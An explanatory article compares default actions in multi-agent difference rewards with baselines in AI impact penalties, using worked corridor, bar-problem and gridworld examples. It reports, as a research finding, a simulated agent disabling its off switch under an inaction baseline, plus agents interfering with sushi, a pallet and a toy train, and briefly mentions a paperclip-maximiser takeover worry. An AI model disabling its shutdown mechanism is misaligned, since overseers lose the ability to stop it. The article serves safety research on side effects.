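# Default actions in difference rewards and inaction baselines in AI impact measures

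## What do difference rewards and impact penalties compare the agent with?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a program, by giving it a numerical reward after it acts and letting it change its behaviour to collect more. Difference rewards and impact penalties are two ways of calculating all or part of that reward. Both compare what happened with a reference case, usually one in which the agent did nothing, did something else or was never there. A difference reward is the difference between the two cases, while an impact penalty lowers the agent's reward according to the size of that difference.

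Difference rewards divide the credit for a team's result among its members, while impact penalties discourage an agent from disturbing things that its task reward does not cover. Few sources compare the two, so a comparison has to start from their definitions.

### Credit for a team's result

In a hypothetical office, a delivery robot shares a corridor with other delivery robots and with people. Every hour, the firm calculates a single score, G, by giving one point for each parcel the robots delivered and subtracting half a point for each minute in which a robot blocked someone's way. G is the world utility, the function that scores the combined outcome of everyone's actions.

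The firm could give every robot G as its reward. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call this a team game and object that it scales very badly. In a large team, so many members affect G that each one struggles to pick out the effect of its own action. A robot that stood in a doorway all hour may see G go up because the robots two floors above did well. The shared score lacks learnability, which is the degree to which a payoff depends on the agent's own action rather than on the actions of others.

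A difference reward raises learnability by subtraction:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here i is one robot, and z is the joint action, a list of what every robot and every person in the corridor did. The list without robot i's entry is z₋ᵢ, and cᵢ is the default action that replaces that entry. G(z) is the actual score, G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ) is the score with the default in place of what robot i did, and Dᵢ is the robot's reward. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) points out that to compute the subtracted term, the designer needs either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to the same moment and replay it.

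David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea at NASA's Ames Research Center around 2000. They started with a world utility, which scores the overall result, and asked what payoffs a designer should give to many separate learning programs so that each program, by pursuing its own payoff, helps raise that utility. They tried their answers on packet routing in computer networks and on the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem, in which each player chooses a night to visit a bar that is boring with too few people and unpleasant with too many.

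The definition doesn't specify cᵢ, and researchers use three kinds of default. An invented example shows how they differ. Robot i took the corridor and blocked people's way for four minutes, and the team delivered ten parcels, so G(z) = 10 − 2 = 8.

**Absence** removes the robot. None of the other robots is blocked, and they deliver seven parcels, so the subtracted term is 7 and Dᵢ is 1. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this default, comparing the joint reward with the reward when one agent is removed and the others stay as they were.

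**A fixed action** is one that the designer picks in advance, such as standing at a charging point that juts into the corridor. The other robots still deliver seven parcels, but the parked robot blocks people for two minutes, so the subtracted term is 6 and Dᵢ is 2. Wolpert and Tumer use "clamping" to mean replacing an agent's part of the joint action with a fixed value. A difference reward that clamps the action to a value chosen in advance is called a wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees his town as it would have been without him.

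Comparing the agent with its absence often means comparing it with a fixed action, the null action. But a null entry in the mathematics does not always correspond to doing nothing in the world. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari used a test problem in which each player picks three of four music formats by naming the one to leave out. Clamping a player's move to zero leaves nothing out, so the player ends up with all four formats, whereas removing the player would mean no formats at all. They tested these as two separate defaults.

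**An expected action** takes the average of G over the things that the robot might have done, weighted by how often it does them. If robot i uses the corridor half the time and the service lift the other half, and the lift would have given a G of 9, the subtracted term is 8.5 and Dᵢ is −0.5. Wolpert and Tumer named this the aristocrat utility. In symbols,

Dᵢ = G(z) − E[G(z₋ᵢ, bᵢ)]

where E is the expected value and bᵢ is an action drawn from robot i's own policy, its rule for choosing actions. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, 2018), a well-known deep-learning method, makes the same subtraction with predicted long-run returns in place of immediate rewards. Averaging the scores is not quite the same as scoring an average action. Wolpert and Tumer use the latter as an easier approximation: in an example with three possible moves, they clamp a player to one third of each, a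 move that no player could really make.

Researchers are still proposing new defaults. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes drawing the default action at random from the agent's own stored experience. This suits robots whose actions are continuous values, such as speeds and angles, rather than choices from a short list.

One hour of work by robot i has now earned it 1, 2 or −0.5 points. Whether this difference affects its choices depends on whether the payoff is factored. A payoff is factored if a change in an agent's action raises that agent's payoff exactly when it raises G.

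### Changes that the task reward does not mention

In the side-effects problem, we no longer assume that anyone has written down G. The firm has only a task reward, r, which gives the robot a point per parcel and ignores everything else in the corridor. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over, but no designer can list every such object. The paper suggests penalising change to the environment in general, which leaves the problem of defining change.

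Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the form that this article of faith usually takes in practice:

r − β · d(s; s′)

The state s is the condition of the surroundings after the robot's action, including which doors are open, where the furniture stands and whether the pot plant is upright. The baseline s′ is the state that s is compared with. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between s and s′ as a number. At every step, the robot receives the task reward minus this number multiplied by β, so a larger β means a heavier penalty. Krakovna and colleagues explain β with the example of an omelette, which an agent cannot make without breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the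 penalty for breaking it.

Three baselines recur in this literature. Suppose the robot starts work at 9:00, when a plant stands upright in the corridor and a crate sits beside the copier. At 9:30 a clerk takes the crate away. At 9:40 the robot tips the plant over, and at 10:00 it rolls a metre forward. Let d be the number of objects whose condition differs from the baseline, excluding the robot and its parcels.

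- The **starting-state baseline** is the corridor as it was at nine. At ten o'clock both the plant and the crate differ from it, so d is 2. The robot pays for something the clerk did, which is the root of interference, the prevention of changes that other people or natural processes would have caused.
- The **inaction baseline** is the corridor as it would be now had the robot done nothing since nine. The crate would be gone and the plant upright, so d is 1. It stays at 1 for as long as the plant lies there, and that continuing charge opens the way to offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects, wanted ones included, to get back to the baseline.
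- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the corridor as it would be had the robot done nothing in place of its last action only. Without the roll forward the plant would still be on its side and the crate still gone, so d is 0. The robot paid for the plant once, at twenty to ten.

"Doing nothing" has to be defined. Krakovna and colleagues assume there is a noop action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Amodei and colleagues describe a null policy, under which a robot might stand still and move no motors. They warn that suddenly stopping may be far from passive if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

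Amodei and colleagues credit the idea to an informal discussion by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong in 2012. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which is dated 2015 on its first page, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) worried about a superintelligent system that receives a goal such as making paperclips and takes over the Earth's resources to pursue it. Their formula is U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R the penalty for impact and μ its weight. They bound u but not R, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for an arbitrarily large penalty. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never comes on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine the start signal passing through something like an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it.

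*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning agents, described most existing approaches to side effects as measuring them against inaction. Krakovna and colleagues then separated the baseline from the deviation measure, so that a designer could choose each independently.

### Four choices

The definitions differ mainly in four choices. This list is derived from both literatures, neither of which lists all four together.

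Difference rewards mainly replace the agent's behaviour with its absence, a fixed action or an expected action. Impact penalties nearly always replace it with inaction, either a noop or an AI that is never switched on. The starting-state baseline is an exception because it is a past state rather than an action.

The default can replace one of the agent's actions or all of them. This choice hardly arises in the bar problem, where each player makes a single move per round, but a robot acts thousands of times a day. The inaction baseline replaces every action since the start, while the stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the latest one. Difference rewards vary in the same way. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), which traces the difference reward to Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 work, computes it by replaying a single step without one agent's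 firefighting effort.

Difference rewards hold other people's behaviour fixed, because the list z₋ᵢ is the same in both terms of the formula for Dᵢ. If a clerk took the stairs because she saw robot i coming, she still takes the stairs in the subtracted term, even though the robot is not there. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) likewise describes difference rewards as replacing one agent's action while other behaviour stays fixed.

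Wolpert and Tumer's original version was more drastic. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* defines an agent's effect set as everything that a change in the agent's state would alter at any later time, and clamps the whole set to zero. This would remove the clerk's trip up the stairs along with the robot. Wolpert and Tumer don't try to work out what she would have done instead. They count this as a strength because the designer can compute the payoff from a record of what happened and the function G, without knowing how the system evolves.

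An inaction baseline usually lets the world keep changing. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), another test environment for side effects, copies the initial state and advances it by the same number of steps without the agent's actions. Because the environment is partly random, the designers use a distribution of outcomes as the baseline instead of a single state. Any simulated person in such a rerun can behave differently. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed that this complicates their own baseline. If the AI failed to start, its builders would probably try to turn it on again, and the comparison would need another way to exclude that.

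The division between the families is not strict here. *COSAC* (2026) extends the aristocrat utility to teams whose members act in turn. It subtracts a term that depends only on the moves before the agent's own, so later teammates' responses count as part of the agent's effect.

**Is the gap signed, absolute or truncated?** A difference reward is signed: robot i can earn a positive or a negative amount. For impact penalties, Krakovna and colleagues write a general form,

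d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

in which x runs over several sources of value, Vₓ is how good a state is with respect to x, wₓ is a weight, and f decides what to do with each gap. The baseline comes first in the subtraction, so a positive gap is a loss.

Let x be any room off the corridor. Vₓ is 1 if people can get into room x and 0 if they cannot, and every room has a weight of 1. The robot leaves a trolley blocking the kitchen door and pushes away a crate that had been blocking the copy room door. The kitchen's gap is 1 and the copy room's is −1. A signed measure adds these gaps to get 0, an absolute measure adds their absolute values to get 2, and a truncated measure counts only the loss, which gives 1.

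Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, is truncated, so it averages only the reductions in how easily each possible state can be reached. Attainable utility, which they also test, takes absolute differences in how much reward the agent could collect under a range of reward functions. Armstrong and Levinstein also use absolute differences in one of their proposals. They take a huge set of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, and define R as the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values for those variables. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines the stepwise inaction baseline with a penalty that averages only the negative changes.

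## Does the default action change what the agent prefers?

Robot i's hour in the corridor earned it 1, 2 or −0.5 points, depending on which default the firm subtracted. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the robot will use the corridor again, because that depends on what it could earn by doing something else. If it had used the service lift, G would have been 9 instead of 8.

| Default | Subtracted score | Reward for the corridor | Reward for the lift |
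|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Charging point | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Expected action | 8.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In every row, the reward for taking the lift is one point higher than the reward for taking the corridor, which is the same as the difference in G. A robot that seeks reward will therefore take the lift whichever default the firm chose. With impact penalties that use an absolute or truncated gap, however, changing the default can change which action is best.

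### Why the default cancels

Let a and a′ be any two actions open to robot i, and let everyone else's behaviour, z₋ᵢ, stay the same. Then

Dᵢ(a) − Dᵢ(a′)

= [G(z₋ᵢ, a) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)] − [G(z₋ᵢ, a′) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)]

= G(z₋ᵢ, a) − G(z₋ᵢ, a′)

The default term, G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ), is the same whether the agent takes action a or a′, so it cancels when the two payoffs are compared. Action a therefore earns more than a′ exactly when it gives a higher G, so the payoff is factored. This holds even if the default is poorly chosen or impossible. In *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer and Agogino (2002) allow the designer to clamp an agent to a state it could never occupy, as long as G is defined for that state.

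The robot doesn't have to know what its colleagues will do. If their behaviour doesn't depend on its choice, the subtracted term has the same expected value for actions a and a′, so it cancels on average when the two are compared. But the default must stay the same while the robot's action varies, so if the default is an expected action, it must be calculated with the same probabilities for both. The proof also covers only one decision at a time. Over a whole day, what the robot did at nine can change the subtracted term at ten.

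Many learning programs use a policy gradient, an estimate of which small change to the agent's policy would raise its expected reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* extends the proof to these programs. Subtracting a term that doesn't depend on the agent's action leaves the estimate correct on average and changes only its variance, which is how much it varies between samples. Giving every agent G as its reward is the same as subtracting zero. Some defaults could produce more variance than subtracting zero does, and the paper gives a condition that guarantees less.

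Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, also starts from the fact that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's action. Huang objects that picking a default by hand takes detailed knowledge of the task and has to be redone for each new task, and therefore draws the default from the agent's stored experience. Huang also argues that averaging over freshly sampled actions would bias the gradient. That seems doubtful, since by Huang's own lemma a sampled default adds no bias as long as the sample doesn't depend on the action taken. A better reason for using stored experience is that the method relies on a learned prediction of the team's return, which can be inaccurate for actions the agent has rarely tried.

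### What the default does change

The default still affects learnability, which Tumer and Agogino measure as a signal-to-noise ratio:

learnability = (sensitivity of the agent's payoff to its own action) ÷ (sensitivity of the agent's payoff to everyone else's actions)

The default affects only the denominator of this fraction, because the subtracted term doesn't contain the agent's action. If the robots two floors above deliver one more parcel, G and the score with robot i removed both go up by one, so Dᵢ doesn't change.

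A good default is therefore one whose score changes with G whenever something unrelated to the robot happens. Some noise usually remains. Tumer and Agogino point out that a payoff generally can't be both factored and completely free of other agents' influence. Under their approximations, the aristocrat utility is the most learnable difference reward.

### The bar problem

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, tested how much the default matters in a variant of the bar problem. Sixty players each choose one of seven nights, every week. A night with y players adds

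φ(y) = y · exp(−y/c)

to G, where c sets the size of a comfortable crowd. This value rises until attendance reaches c and then falls. With c = 3, a night with three players is worth about 1.1. Spreading the sixty players as evenly as possible puts eight or nine on each night and gives a G of about 3.5. The best arrangement has three players on each of six nights and the other 42 crammed into the seventh, for a G of about 6.6. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the same pattern in an earlier version of the game, whose best outcome had six players on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on one.

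Anyone who wanted a pleasant evening would leave the crowd of 42 for one of the good nights. A player who receives a difference reward has no reason to move, because adding a fourth person to a good night lowers G by about 0.05, while one person more or less in the crowd barely changes G.

The learning method is deliberately simple. Each player estimates the reward for each night from past rewards, giving recent weeks more weight. It then picks a night at random, favouring those with higher estimates. For an initial period before this, all the players choose at random to build up experience.

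Wolpert and Tumer compared G itself as a payoff with three difference rewards, each using a different clamp. The null clamp, a row of seven zeros, keeps the player at home. The all-ones clamp sends the player to the bar on all seven nights. The average clamp puts one seventh of the player in the bar on each night. They arrived at the average clamp by looking for the clamp that would maximise learnability, which, after several approximations, was each player's own average past action. For simplicity, they gave all the players the same clamp, guessing that the typical player would choose every night equally often.

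Over 100 runs, players with the average clamp quickly reached the best possible G, while players with the null clamp quickly reached a good but lower level. Players did very poorly with the all-ones clamp or with G itself as their reward. All four rewards are factored, so in any given week each would have ranked a player's seven options in the same order, but the players differed in how well they could discover that order.

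The number of players mattered most when everyone received G. That payoff worked adequately in small groups, but as trials grew to 320 players, it became harder for each player to detect its own effect. The difference rewards worked much better in large groups, though how well depended on the clamp.

Wolpert and Tumer then had each player attend several nights a week, choosing among seven fixed patterns of attendance. They raised c with the number of nights, from 3 for one night to 15 for six, to keep the bar about equally congested. At three nights, the all-ones clamp did almost as well as the null clamp, and all three difference rewards did much better than G. By six nights, the all-ones clamp matched the average clamp. As the number of nights rose, performance fell slightly with the null clamp and much more with G, while the average clamp did well throughout.

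A rough calculation, which Wolpert and Tumer don't give, accounts for most of this. On any night when the player's action and the clamp match exactly, the subtraction removes other people's influence completely. The larger the mismatch, the more noise gets through. Squaring the mismatch for each night and adding up the seven results gives an approximate measure of the noise:

| Nights attended | Null clamp | All-ones clamp | Average clamp |
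|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.71 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.86 |

In the table, as in the experiment, the all-ones clamp is far behind at one night, close to the null clamp at three and close to the average clamp at six. The average clamp has the lowest figure in every row because an average is the fixed value with the smallest expected squared distance from the values it averages. The figures match the experiment less well when compared across rows. The null clamp at six nights has the same figure as the all-ones clamp at one night but performed much better. The higher c is probably part of the reason, since it flattens the curve, so the same mismatch produces less noise.

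The average clamp requires the most information, but it was less sensitive to how much the players experimented. When each player attends one night a week, a player using the null clamp needs to know only how many people came on its own night. The all-ones clamp requires attendance figures for the other six nights, and the average clamp requires them for all seven.

Tumer and Agogino note that the null clamp also has a counterpart in economics, which is to make each person bear the costs they impose on others. Wolpert and Tumer's other payoffs performed better, which they present as a substantial improvement on the most natural version of that remedy.

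*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* repeats the comparison between difference rewards and G with a modern learning algorithm. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads at random across a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each agent's difference reward is computed by replaying the step with the agent's movement but without its firefighting. The burn score, which measures how long the cells burned (lower is better), was 26.6% when every agent received the team's reward and 20.9% when each received a difference reward, with the same learning algorithm. The score was lower with the difference reward in all eight pairs of runs.

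The benchmark also includes a local reward, which an agent receives for each cell it treats on or beside the fire. An agent can easily learn to earn this reward, but two agents can both receive it for treating the same cell, even if the second treatment doesn't help. The local reward also did worse than the difference reward in all eight pairs.

A fourth version replaced the replays with learned predictions, as in COMA, and did no better than the shared reward. The predictors tracked the team's return well, but their estimates of the credit for individual actions were 9 to 42 times larger than those measured by replay. The proof guarantees the right ranking only when the designer has the right G for the action the agent took, and an estimate of that G can contain errors that no choice of default will cancel.

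### Why the proof fails for most impact penalties

Neither literature contains the following example, which is a new application of Krakovna and colleagues' general formula for impact penalties.

An agent works in a building where one bystander needs to get into various rooms. It has three possible actions, which earn task rewards of 5, 6 and 5. They leave the bystander able to reach 4, 6 and 9 rooms. Call the task reward r, the number of rooms V, and the number of rooms she could reach under the default b. With β = 1, the agent's total reward is

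- r − (b − V) with a signed gap,
- r − |b − V| with an absolute gap,
- r − max(b − V, 0) with a truncated gap.

Each cell below gives the totals for the first, second and third action, with the winner in bold.

| Rooms under the default | Signed | Absolute | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5, 8, **10** | **5**, 4, 0 | 5, **6**, 5 |
| 6 | 3, 6, **8** | 3, **6**, 2 | 3, **6**, 5 |
| 9 | 0, 3, **5** | 0, 3, **5** | 0, 3, **5** |

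With a signed gap, the agent always prefers the third action. The total is r + V − b, and b is the same for all three actions, so it cancels as the default does in a difference reward. The agent therefore maximises r + V, which corresponds to G.

With an absolute gap, b is inside the absolute value, so it can't cancel. A change from four rooms to six adds 2 to the penalty if the default is four rooms, but subtracts 2 if the default is six. With a truncated gap, the same change leaves the penalty unchanged in the first case and subtracts 2 in the second.

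A theorem in Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* leads to the same conclusion. A payoff is factored if and only if it is an increasing function of G when everything outside the agent's influence stays fixed. Wolpert and Tumer weren't writing about impact penalties, but the test applies to them too. As the bystander gains access to more rooms, the reward rises until she has b rooms, then falls if the gap is absolute or stays level if it is truncated, so neither version is factored.

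All three measures agree in the bottom row because no action gives the bystander more than nine rooms. When the default is at least as good as anything the agent can bring about, every gap is a loss or zero, so how the measure treats gains doesn't matter. At lower defaults, with an absolute gap, the agent prefers the first action when b is below 4.5, the second when b is between 4.5 and 8, and the third when b is above 8. With a truncated gap, it prefers the second action when b is below 7 and the third when b is above 7.

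The default can change the agent's preference only if the penalty is also heavy enough. If β is less than a third, the agent prefers the second action in every cell of the table, because that action's extra point of task reward outweighs any penalty for what happens to the bystander.

The most troubling result is that the agent chooses the first action over the second, even though the first earns less task reward and leaves the bystander with fewer rooms. The agent chooses it only because it leaves her with four rooms, the same number as the default. A truncated gap can't produce this result, because an action that is better for the task and no worse for the bystander never has a larger truncated penalty and so always scores higher.

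### Why not use a signed gap?

A signed gap would solve the problem of the default by turning the penalty into a second goal. The agent would try to raise V as far as it could, so it would matter a great deal whether V was a good measure of what people want. Designers use impact penalties because they don't have a complete measure of that kind. A signed gap also lets gains offset losses, as with the kitchen and copy room doors.

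Difference rewards have the same weakness because they reproduce G's ranking, including any mistakes. If the firm's G doesn't account for pot plants, no choice of default will give the robot a reason to avoid them.

Krakovna and colleagues tested absolute and truncated gaps in a small simulated world where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the same task and truncated relative reachability as the deviation measure, the agent left the switch alone when the baseline was the starting state and disabled it when the baseline was inaction. They chose the best of eight values of the penalty weight β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the difference.

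With an absolute gap, the agent left the switch alone under both baselines, probably because disabling the switch lets the agent reach more states than it could have by doing nothing and being switched off. An absolute gap penalises this gain, while a truncated gap ignores it. But the result depends on how interruption works. Krakovna and colleagues report that it doesn't hold in another test environment, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also warn that penalising every difference can hinder desirable changes, which is why the agent prefers the first action in the bystander example.

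### Choosing a default for a penalty

In research on difference rewards, Wolpert and Tumer recommend a default close to the agent's typical action. Huang lets the default change as the agent gains experience, and the wildfire benchmark uses one that its simulator can replay exactly. These are sensible ways to make learning faster or computation easier. Because the default cancels, a poor choice mainly slows training.

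The advice from the bar problem doesn't carry over to an absolute or truncated impact penalty, because there the default is part of the goal. Choosing b means choosing how many rooms the bystander should have, or at least how many she can lose before the agent is penalized. Suppose the agent has usually taken the first action. Following the advice would mean setting the default at four rooms, and an absolute penalty would then make the first action score highest, even though the second is better for both the task and the bystander. If the reward were easier to learn, the agent would only settle on the first action sooner.

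## Does any default action reproduce the starting-state baseline?

In the corridor example, a clerk took the crate away half an hour after the robot started work, but the starting-state baseline still has the crate beside the copier. To get the same comparison from a difference reward, the designer would need a default action for the robot under which the crate stays there. Ordinary defaults don't achieve this, because the clerk would still have taken the crate if the robot had stayed at its charging point or if the firm had never bought it.

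A difference reward replaces one agent's behaviour and leaves the rest of the world running. The starting-state baseline cancels every change since deployment, whoever caused it. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of impact measures, defines the baselines in a way that shows when they match. Let s₀ be the starting state, and let T∅ be the rule that moves the world forward one step while the agent does nothing. After t steps, the starting-state baseline is s₀ and the inaction baseline is T∅ applied t times to s₀. They agree at every step only if

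T∅(s₀) = s₀

which means that nothing in the world changes unless the agent changes it.

A designer could reproduce the starting-state baseline in the corridor by choosing a default in which the robot guards the crate and turns the clerk away. But that default is itself interference, and the robot would also have to prevent every other change during the day. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the moving hands of a clock as an example of a change that the starting-state baseline can penalise. Wolpert and Tumer's more drastic clamping, which resets everything the agent affected, doesn't help either, because the robot didn't affect the crate.

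The designer could instead clamp everyone and everything at once. It follows from the definitions, though neither literature says so, that the reward would then be

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(s₀)

Using the starting state as the baseline in a difference reward subtracts a constant from G. This does no harm, but it removes none of the noise from other agents, so the robot might as well receive G. The same baseline can change what the agent does when it is used in an impact penalty.

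### A world that stands still and a world that moves

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put.

In the Box environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per move. The box moves only when the agent pushes it, so a default action, the noop repeated at every step, reproduces the starting state. The starting-state and inaction baselines are therefore identical.

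The Sushi environment is a restaurant with a conveyor belt. After each of the agent's actions, the belt carries a dish one square to the right, and a diner at the end eats it when it arrives. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, with no penalty for moving and no reward for the dish. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps by going left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or by stepping into the dish's square, which knocks the dish off the belt.

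Since the two routes earn the same task reward, even a very small penalty can determine which one the agent takes. The test therefore shows which route a penalty leads the agent to prefer, but little about how strong that effect is.

### How the experiments worked

The agents used tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state and corrects the entries as the agent gains experience. Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with three deviation measures. Two of these were relative reachability and attainable utility. The third, unreachability, is simpler:

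d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

R is 1 if the agent is already at the baseline state s′ and 0 if it can never get there. If the agent is elsewhere but can reach s′, R either falls as the number of steps needed grows or, in an undiscounted version, stays at 1. Absolute and truncated differences were also tried for the other two measures.

Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Its rate of random exploration fell gradually over the first 9,000 and was zero for the last 1,000. A perfect model of the environment supplied the outcome of each noop.

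Krakovna and colleagues judged the agents by a hidden performance score that measured both reaching the goal and doing so safely. They scaled it so that 1 was the best possible performance and 0 was the unsafe behaviour, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. As in the off-switch test, they tried eight weights for each penalty and used the best. This favours the penalties, because a designer who could measure performance so completely would have little need for an impact penalty.

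| Penalty | Box, every baseline | Sushi, starting state | Sushi, inaction or stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0 | No interference | Near 1 |
| Relative reachability | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Attainable utility | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |

An agent with no penalty scored 0 in the Box environment and 0.8 in Sushi, where it left the dish alone most of the time. In Sushi, adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with a starting-state baseline made the agent perform worse than it did with no penalty.

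### Why the agent takes the dish

A simplified calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose the dish can be on the belt, off the belt or eaten, and that the agent can put it back after removing it. All three conditions are reachable at the start, but only one is reachable once the diner has eaten the dish. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline therefore gives a penalty of two thirds if the agent leaves the dish alone and zero if the agent removes it.

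With the inaction baseline, the diner also eats the dish in the comparison, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty. Taking it incurs a penalty of two thirds if the gap is absolute and none if the gap is truncated. Either way, the agent no longer has a reason to take it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this idea into a formal test. Remove the task reward, so that only the penalty or bonus for side effects is left. There is an interference incentive if some other behaviour now earns more than the default:

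W(π) > W(π′) for some policy π

Here π′ is the default policy, such as doing nothing, and W is the total that a policy can expect from the start.

The test explains the results in Sushi. An absolute or truncated penalty can't fall below zero. With an inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing stays at the baseline and gets zero penalty, so no other behaviour can get a lower one. With a starting-state baseline, an agent that does nothing can be penalised for changes made by others, and it may reduce its penalty by preventing them. The argument for inaction assumes a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, actual events can differ from the simulated ones even if the agent does nothing, and the 2020 paper leaves a general solution to later work.

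The inaction baseline also works only if the gap is not signed. With a signed gap, the baseline would cancel out, as it did in the bystander example, and the agent would try to keep as many states reachable as possible. It would take the dish whether the baseline was inaction or the starting state. This cancellation is useful in a difference reward because it removes the effect of a bad default, but here it would remove the effect of a good one.

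The 2020 experiments included a case very close to this one. The agent received a bonus for being able to complete unknown future tasks, each of which was to reach some state of the world. Without a baseline, this bonus is equivalent to a signed comparison with the starting state, since the starting state contributes only a constant. This time, the agent had to take a longer route to interfere with the sushi, and it did so once per episode. When the bonus covered only tasks that would also have been achievable by default, the agent never interfered. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with the bonus restricted to those tasks.

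The paper also gives a minimal example with two states, in which the world cannot return from the second to the first. By default the world moves to the second state, but the agent can keep it in the first. Without a baseline, the agent has an incentive to keep it there unless future tasks in the second state are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks in the first, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, this threshold is 100.

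Turner and colleagues tested interference in a different gridworld, where a pallet moves towards a person and the agent can block it. They used a planning agent with a perfect model of the environment, so poor predictions can't explain its behaviour. The agent stopped the pallet when it used attainable utility with the starting-state baseline. The blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that the two teams' separate comparisons gave similar results, except for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch environment.

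### Why unreachability doesn't interfere

The agent with the unreachability penalty left the sushi alone even with the starting-state baseline. The belt moves the dish as soon as the agent acts, and after that the agent can't restore the starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum of 1. Because the penalty is the same at every step and both routes have the same number of steps, it gives the agent no reason to prefer either route. The blog post says that the penalty avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

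A penalty that is already at its maximum can't discourage further damage. If the agent in the restaurant could also smash the plates, doing so wouldn't increase its unreachability penalty.

The same flaw caused the failure in the Box environment. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push the box back, but then it ends up on the other side of the box. Because it can't restore the starting state exactly, the penalty reaches 1 whether the box is in a corner or in the open, so the agent takes the shorter path.

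The 2020 experiments found this again with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. In Sushi, that reward was always zero and the agent didn't interfere. In two puzzles where the agent had to collect coins without getting boxes stuck, collecting a coin was itself irreversible. The agent caused two side effects per episode in one puzzle and three in the other, the same as an agent without the reward.

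### The case for the starting state

The starting state is easy to use as a baseline because, as *SafeLife 1.0* notes, it requires no computation, whereas an inaction baseline requires simulating what would have happened. A designer can record the starting state of a room, but would need a model of the clerk to know whether she would have taken the crate.

The starting state may also be worth preserving. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually been acting on their preferences in a place before a robot arrives. If a vase has survived in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is untrodden, people must have avoided it, and the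 robot should probably do the same.

This supports caution about changing the world, but it doesn't favour the starting state over inaction. Shah and colleagues use the same observation to explain the appeal of the inaction baseline: if people have already arranged things well, acting is more likely to spoil them than doing nothing. People also arrange processes. The owner of the sushi restaurant wants dishes to move along the belt and customers to eat them, which a snapshot of one dish halfway along doesn't show. Turner and colleagues similarly link the starting-state baseline to the assumption that people have set up the state of the world, and the inaction baseline to the assumption that they have set up its processes.

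Shah and colleagues tested the difference with a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the agent steps on it. An agent penalised for departing from the starting state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. An agent using relative reachability with an inaction baseline left the train running.

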